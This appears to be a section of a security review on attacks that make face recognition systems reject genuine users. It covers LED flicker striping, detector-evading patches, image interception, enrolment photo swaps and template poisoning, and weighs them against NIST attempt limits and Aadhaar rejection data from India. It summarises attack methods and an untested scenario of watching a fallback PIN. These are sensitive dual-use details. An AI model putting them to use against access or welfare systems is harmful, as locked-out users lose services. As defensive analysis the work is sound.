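The studies of these routes report no real-world incidents. Their results come from laboratories, simulations and tests on ordinary devices, and few of the studies measured how often the system rejected a genuine user.

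### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Most cameras in face recognition systems have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row. If a lamp switches on and off very quickly, the sensor exposes some rows while the lamp is on and others while it is off, so the image comes out striped. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, used this effect to attack face recognition. They claim that nobody in the room would notice the flicker, but they base this on earlier research that put the limit of human perception at about 200 flickers a second and describe no test with observers.

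The stripes multiply the original image. If $r_i$ is the light that row $i$ collects, as a share of the normal amount, a pixel of brightness $x_{ij}$ becomes

$$x'_{ij} = r_i\,x_{ij}$$

A pixel of brightness 120 in a row that collects half the usual light therefore drops to 60, a change of 60 levels. Most of the digital attacks described earlier allow a change of about eight. People in the room can't see the attack, but it is obvious to anyone who looks at the recorded image. The attacker also doesn't need to compute a gradient, because the same stripes disrupt any face.

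Wide dark stripes cover enough of the eyes, nose and mouth to stop the system from finding a face. Fang and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, and note that it can shut out a legitimate user as well as hide someone from a camera. They photographed three volunteers with a phone under a commercial LED lamp and tested three face detectors: Dlib, which looks for edge patterns typical of faces, and the neural networks MTCNN and RetinaFace. Under steady light, all three found every face. Under the flickering lamp, MTCNN and RetinaFace missed every face at all six flicker speeds and at distances of 18, 23 and 28 cm, while Dlib missed 93% to 98%.

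Three faces are a very small sample, however many photographs there are of each. The description also implies 60 images per distance, but a rate such as 95.67% is impossible with 60 images and would fit 300. The 28 cm distance is meant to represent access control, but many door cameras have to work from farther away, where the lamp may supply less of the light on the face. Fang and colleagues say the attack still worked with daylight from a window and an ordinary lamp, but give no success rates for those conditions.

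The camera settings also helped the attack. The exposure was 1/4,000 of a second, short enough for a row to be exposed entirely while the lamp was dark. An exposure of 1/100 of a second would span five full cycles of the slowest flicker in the detection tests, so every row would receive the same amount of light and the stripes would disappear. Fang and colleagues argue that an attacker can adjust the lamp to suit other exposures. But to leave any row fully dark at 1/100 of a second, the lamp would have to stay off for at least that long. With equal light and dark phases, it would flicker at most 50 times a second, well below the limit that the claim of invisibility depends on.

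### "Dodging" that makes strangers match

The same study includes an attack on face verification called "dodging". The name is misleading here because the attack causes a false acceptance by making photographs of two different people match. Narrow stripes add false contours to the face but leave it detectable. When both photographs have the stripes, their embeddings move closer together.

With the wider of two narrow stripe patterns, the matchers Dlib, FaceNet and ArcFace accepted every pair of different people at 18 cm. With the finer pattern, FaceNet accepted all of them, Dlib 89% and ArcFace 69%. These rates depend on the enrolled photograph having stripes too, so the attacker must have controlled the lamp when the victim enrolled.

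In a lockout, the user has enrolled under ordinary light and now stands under the flickering lamp. Only the new photograph has stripes, which should push the two embeddings apart and lower the genuine score. Fang and colleagues didn't measure this case, so the false rejections they demonstrate all come from the detection stage.

They tested a defence, a filter that removes brightness changes at the frequency of the stripes. At the four faster flicker speeds, filtering let Dlib find all the faces again and MTCNN at least 93% of them, but RetinaFace only 27% to 67%. At the two slowest speeds, which produce the widest stripes, it recovered no faces for any detector, so an attacker would choose those speeds. Filtering also undid between 13% and 52% of the false matches, and a network that fills in missing parts of an image helped little. A longer exposure or a sensor that exposes all its rows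 at once might help more, but they tested neither.

### Refused before any comparison

When the detector finds no face, the system has nothing to crop, so it computes no embedding and makes no prediction for a monitor to check. A wider box or a more robust matcher can't help in that case. Each later stage can also refuse the user, which raises the overall chance of refusal. If a disturbance made each of three stages refuse a user 20% of the time, independently of the others, the system would turn the user away about 49% of the time.

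Attacks can disrupt the detection stage on commercial devices too. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, designed printed cheek patches without knowledge of the target detectors. They mapped the parts of a face that each of several public detectors relied on, combined the maps, and optimised the patches to shift the detectors' focus away from the face. In tests with 17 participants, the patches defeated detection on four makes of smartphone, a laptop and a surveillance camera, and hats or glasses made no difference.

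Like the forehead patch described earlier, these patches are no use for a lockout. But the finding that detectors from different makers depend on similar parts of the face still applies. An attacker may therefore be able to disrupt a detector he has never examined if he can get a pattern into the picture without touching the user.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker placed on the camera lens, with a pattern of dots chosen to make a classifier mislabel what the camera sees. The dots blur because they are so close to the lens, so the sticker can't reproduce the fine pixel noise used in digital attacks. The same pattern also has to work on every image, whatever the angle or scale. *GhostImage* (2020) describes a remote attack that needs no access to the camera's hardware, its firmware or the images it takes. The attacker needs only a camera of the same type, but succeeds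 more often if they also know the classifier's parameters. Both studies attacked object classifiers, so they show that an attacker can tamper with the optical path, but not how often a face system would refuse its users.

### Altering the image between camera and server

An attacker who controls the connection can change individual pixels, as the digital attacks on face verification assume. In those attacks, changing pixels by one or two brightness levels was often enough when the attacker had full access to the neural network. The attacker can also target one user without affecting others, which isn't possible with a lamp or a sticker. But he needs the neural network itself or a good substitute, and has to make the change while the user waits.

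Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who intercepts the pictures that people upload to the web. Their defence modifies each picture slightly before the attacker can intercept it, so that further changes are less likely to alter the classifier's output. The method made CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs more robust. To protect face recognition at a door, the camera would have to modify the image before it left the device, and the modified image would still have to match the template. Nobody appears to have tried this on faces, or to have measured how many genuine users an interceptor could get rejected.

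The usual protection is cryptographic. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, lists encrypted channels, timestamps and challenge-response schemes among the defences for biometric systems, along with physical isolation, such as matching on a smart card. Like a monitor that rejects every tampered image, these measures protect against impostors but not against lockouts. An attacker on the connection could in any case block the image altogether. The measures do make the attack harder to disguise, because the operator sees a communication fault instead of an ordinary failed match.

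### Swapped photographs at enrolment

Interception does more lasting damage if it happens during registration. In *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, Cole, Newman and Lin (2021) considered an attacker who has taken over the victim's home router and replaces some of the ten registration photographs with his own. When five of the ten were his, the system recognised both the attacker and the real user more than 90% of the time. In a small check on BioID, a commercial face authentication app, the researchers enrolled a woman and a man in one account, and the app let both of them in.

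This is another false acceptance, designed to go unnoticed. To lock the user out, the attacker could replace all ten photographs, so that the account contained only the attacker's face. Cole and colleagues didn't test that version. Their detector identified tampered registrations with more than 90% accuracy, but it might well miss this one, because it is designed to detect embeddings that blend two people's features and all ten photographs would show the same person. A member of staff comparing the photographs with an identity card would notice the swap immediately.

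Tampering with training data can also cause false rejections, but the strongest attacks tend to cause false acceptances instead. In *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system*, Garofalo (2018) added one crafted image to the training data for a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around a single person's embeddings. In the most vulnerable configuration, with 30 training images, the overall error on the validation images rose from 3.5% to 41%. The share of strangers accepted rose from 0.7% to 44%, so most of the added errors were false acceptances. Garofalo suggests that less effective attack images mainly cause false rejections, which make the system unusable rather than insecure, but gives no rate for them. *Fishy Faces*, a related paper by Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018), reports an "authentication error" above 50% for its best attacks, which shouldn't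 be read as a false rejection rate either.

Training on 90 images instead of 30 cut the error under attack from 41% to 16%. A tighter boundary brought it down to 2% but, as usual, caused more false rejections. Noisy data can also make a system accept more fakes. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) describes an attacker who submits so much of it that the acceptance threshold drops.

### Templates that drift away from their owner

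Some systems keep updating a user's template after enrolment to account for changes such as a new beard or ageing. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, says that Apple's Face ID may update its template after a successful match, or after a failed one if the user promptly enters the correct passcode. An attacker can exploit such updates to make the template less like its owner's face.

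Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, worked this out for a system whose template $c$ is the average of $n$ images. When a new image $x$ is similar enough to the template, the system updates it to

$$c' = c + \frac{x-c}{n}$$

The attacker submits fake faces, for example printed ones, each as far from the current template as the update rule allows and all in the direction of his own face. If that limit is a distance of 1 and $n$ is 10, each fake moves the template by 0.1, so an attacker whose face is 2 units away needs 20 fakes. This assumes the system keeps $n$ fixed, giving old images less and less weight. If it never discards an image, $n$ grows with each update, each fake moves the template less than the last, and the attacker needs at least 64.

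Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack for 40 people. With $n$ fixed at 10, the system accepted the real user about as often after five fakes as before the attack, but after ten fakes it accepted most victims markedly less often. The matcher was old and weak, and had accepted several users less than half the time even before the attack. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) extended the attack to other matchers, several templates per user and attackers with less knowledge in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*.

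The clearest figures for how often the real user is rejected come from later experiments by Biggio's group, as reported by Lovisotto and colleagues. The false rejection rate rose above 40% after five fakes and above 90% after ten. Those experiments discarded old images and started from five enrolled images instead of ten, which roughly halves the number of fakes required. In Lovisotto and colleagues' own tests on modern face networks, with ten enrolled images and none discarded, the attacker often gained access while false rejections of the real user hardly rose. Lovisotto and colleagues wanted to keep false rejections low, because a user who can't get in will re-enrol and remove the attacker's fakes. Re-enrolment would also end a lockout, but only after the user had spent some time locked out.

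To cause a rejection this way, the attacker must first achieve a series of false acceptances, because the system learns from each fake only after accepting it as the victim. Anyone who can do that could usually have gained access as the victim already. The attacker also has to know how the matcher and the update rule work, although Russu found that a photograph from a social network could replace the stored template if the attacker used more fakes.

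Russu's countermeasure compares the current template with an earlier version and restores the earlier one if the template has moved too far within a few updates. In the one attacker–victim pair shown, it caught the attack after four updates. An attacker could take smaller steps to avoid detection. Lovisotto and colleagues also object that the check would block legitimate updates, because a beard or a change of pose can move the template a long way in one direction too.

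They check instead whether successive updates point the same way, which detected more than 99% of attacks by the time the second fake was submitted. This should also work against an attacker who only wants to lock the user out. He can push the template in any direction, but he has to keep pushing the same way because random steps would largely cancel out. The detector also flagged about 8% of honest updates with FaceNet, and about 14% when the user was wearing glasses. If the system discards those updates, the template falls behind the user's real appearance, and some genuine users will fail to match even without an attack.

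## What repeated rejection does to an access system

A rejected user will usually try again, so a single false rejection often delays them by only a few seconds. To lock someone out, an attacker has to cause repeated rejections, and the result depends on the system's rules for failed attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set such rules for the online services of US government agencies. They don't cover doors, but designers of door access systems face the same choices.

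### The limits in the US guidelines

The guidelines cover biometrics, which are bodily or behavioural traits such as faces and fingerprints. The table gives their main figures.

| Rule | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance of impostors who make no special effort | One in 10,000 or better, for every demographic group | Required |
| False rejection | Under 5% | Recommended |
| Acceptance of impostors who use a fake, such as a mask | Under 7% | Recommended |
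| Consecutive failures before delays begin | At most 5, or 10 with a check for fakes | Required |
| Delay before each further attempt | At least 30 seconds | Required |
| Consecutive failures before the system disables the biometric | At most 50, or 100 with a check for fakes | Required |

Face recognition must include a check for fakes, so the higher limits on failed attempts apply if that check meets NIST's requirements. A user could then fail ten times without a delay and 90 more times with a delay before each attempt, which would take at least 45 minutes. The system must then disable the biometric and offer another factor, such as a PIN, "if such an alternative method is already available". NIST also requires agencies to give every user a non-biometric option, and allows biometrics only in combination with a physical item such as a phone or security key.

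The recommended limit on false rejections is 500 times as high as the mandatory limit on false acceptances. The earlier limit on false acceptances was one in 1,000, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. NIST explains that designers usually choose a threshold that keeps false acceptances low, because a false rejection "can often be mitigated by repeating the measurement" or by using another method.

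### Trying again under attack

Suppose a genuine user has a 1% chance of rejection at each attempt and the attempts are independent. The probability of five rejections in a row is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. If an attack causes a rejection nine times in ten, the probability is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

The first figure is far too low for real users, because whatever caused the first failure is often still there at the second attempt. In trials of Aadhaar, India's national identity system, the system falsely rejected a person's best finger 4.94% of the time with one attempt and 2.47% of the time with three, according to slides from a 2012 talk that NIST hosts. If failures were independent, the three-attempt rate would have been about 0.012%, but retrying helped only about half of the people rejected at first. The measured rates are averages for the better devices, at a false acceptance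 rate of one in 10,000, the same as NIST's present limit.

Correlation between attempts can also help an attacker. If an attack always works on 90% of users and never on the rest, the probability that a randomly chosen user is rejected five times in a row is 0.9, compared with 0.59 if each attempt independently had a 90% chance of rejection. An average success rate over many photographs doesn't show how often the same person would be rejected repeatedly.

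The attack also has to persist. A flickering lamp or a corrupted enrolment record keeps causing rejections by itself, but an attacker who intercepts photographs in transit has to alter each new one. NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once a user gets in, so one unaltered photograph can reset the count towards the limit on failed attempts.

No study of these attacks appears to have measured consecutive rejections on a working access system. The closest evidence is Fang and colleagues' small lamp test, in which two detectors missed every face. The 0.59 figure is therefore an illustration, and the true value could be higher or lower.

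### Attempt limits and thresholds

The next table shows how the number of permitted attempts affects two attackers. One spoils a genuine user's attempts, and the other is a stranger who shows his own face to a system that falsely accepts one impostor in 10,000. The figures assume that attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed | User fails them all, attack works 90% of the time | User fails them all, attack works 99% of the time | Stranger gets in |
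|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 1% |

A lower limit on attempts gives an impostor fewer chances to be accepted, but it also means that an attacker trying to lock out a valid user has fewer photographs to spoil. If the limit is 100 attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time will almost never exhaust it. But the user is unlikely to stand at a camera for 45 minutes and will probably give up or use another factor long before then.

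The limit on attempts protects less against a prepared impostor. If a system accepts 7% of attempts with a fake, the upper bound NIST recommends, the impostor has a 52% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts and a 30% chance in five. These chances would be lower if a fake that fails once tends to keep failing.

Loosening the match threshold protects genuine users but helps strangers, the reverse of limiting attempts. An agency that already accepts one impostor in 10,000 can't loosen it under the guidelines. Biometric Update attributes the stricter limit to better technology, and a better matcher may well meet it without rejecting more ordinary users. But if the matcher hasn't changed, the stricter limit requires a higher threshold, which makes it easier for an attacker to force a rejection.

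NIST recognises that attackers can use attempt limits to lock people out. For authentication in general, it suggests a challenge to screen out bots, waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, and checks on whether the location or timing of an attempt is normal for that user. These measures help when someone else makes the failed attempts in the user's name. In a forced rejection the user makes the attempts himself, so he passes the bot challenge and his location looks normal, while the growing waits keep him out for longer.

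An attacker who can make attempts in the user's name doesn't need an adversarial perturbation, because he can show the camera his own face until the system disables the biometric. Under NIST's rules, he would first need the user's phone or security key, and at a door he might need the user's badge.

### What false rejections cost in India

The harm to people turned away is best documented for failures that no attacker caused. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, had about 1.34 billion living holders and had carried out more than 170 billion authentications by March 2026, according to the Indian government's press office (PIB, 2026). People use it to collect subsidised food and pensions, among other things. Most of the evidence on failures concerns fingerprints.

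According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), the share of biometric transactions that matched ranged from 90.9% to 95.0% between 2013 and early 2018, compared with 98% for fingerprints in the 2012 trial. The ministry notes that a rejection may be correct, for example when an impostor made the attempt, so the remaining 5% to 9% is an upper limit on false rejections.

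Authentication failed more often for government services. The head of the agency that runs Aadhaar told India's Supreme Court that the success rate had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88%, according to Biometric Update. He also said that the agency counted an authentication as successful even if it took several attempts on the same day. If the 88% followed that rule, the 12% who failed were rejected on every attempt that day.

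*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) reports that 94,030 of 3.77 million food ration cards, or 2.5%, failed authentication between 1 and 16 December 2017. In two districts the rate was above 5%. Biometric mismatch caused about 92% of the failures. Most of the cards that failed in December had not failed in November. The 5,264 that had were about twice as many as chance would predict if the November rate was similar.

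Singh and Chhatre also found that the error messages didn't give the reason for a failed fingerprint match, which could be a dirty scanner, a badly placed finger or a poor image. An attack that forced mismatches would be hard to identify from these messages.

People in India who fail biometric authentication don't always lose their rations. *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, explains that the law requires organisations to accept other identification and forbids them from refusing service to someone who is unable to authenticate. A member of parliament had asked whether any survey measured how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits because authentication failed, and the ministry's answer mentions no such survey.

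*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, an independent study by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), used randomised and natural experiments to examine stricter biometric requirements in India's largest welfare programme. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. That total covers the reforms as a whole, so it isn't a count of failed matches. The Wire describes an elderly woman named Oram who, because of failed authentication, received neither food rations nor her pension in the last 16 months of her life.

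The same programme is now adding face recognition. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) reports that it is being introduced for ration distribution, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology recommends it for older people and manual labourers with worn fingerprints. For them the face check is already the fallback, so a forced rejection would leave them with fewer alternatives than most users have. None of these sources reports that anyone has attacked the system in this way.

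### When the fallback is weaker

A fallback lets a rejected user keep the service, but it can also let the wrong person in. In October 2026, the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported that Kushinagar district would use a code sent to a person's phone to approve their rations if biometric checks failed. NIST classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", its label for methods that are less secure but still necessary for some public services. An agency that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative and warn users of the risk.

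PINs are harder to rank. NIST allows four-digit PINs, with at most ten wrong entries in a row. With ten guesses, someone would find a randomly chosen PIN 0.1% of the time, which matches the chance in the table above for a stranger who shows his own face ten times. But people don't choose PINs at random, and anyone who has watched the user type the PIN will get it right the first time.

An attacker might turn a false rejection into a false acceptance by watching the genuine user enter a fallback PIN. If a lamp makes the face check fail, the user has to type the PIN at the door, where the attacker can see it. The attacker can return later and often reach the PIN prompt by failing the face check himself. He can then enter the PIN, provided he also has any badge or phone that the system requires.

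Only parts of this sequence are documented. Researchers have produced the rejections in laboratory tests, and NIST's rules require the switch to another factor. The idea that an attacker would use the switch to learn a PIN and then get in is an inference that none of the studies discussed here tested.

When a guard has to check everyone the system rejects, an attack also adds to the guard's work. Suppose 1,000 employees arrive in a morning and the system at first rejects 5% of them, half of whom get in by retrying, as in the Aadhaar trials. At a minute each, checking the other 25 takes the guard less than half an hour. If a lamp at the entrance makes the system reject everyone, the checks take almost 17 hours. The guard may then start letting people in without checking them, which would also let an impostor in. This too is an inference, although the extra work follows directly from the number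 of rejections.

IANS's *Centre relaxes PSS procurement norms for MP farmers facing Aadhaar biometric failures* (2026) gives an example of a careful manual check, for farmers in Madhya Pradesh who couldn't sell their crops at the government's support price because their fingerprints repeatedly failed. Under a one-time exemption, a farmer who has used up all permitted attempts must come to the procurement centre in person for an identity check and then nominate a representative. The representative must pass phone-code, biometric and photograph checks before the sale goes through. The government pays only into the farmer's own registered bank account, so an impostor who passed every check still wouldn't receive the money.
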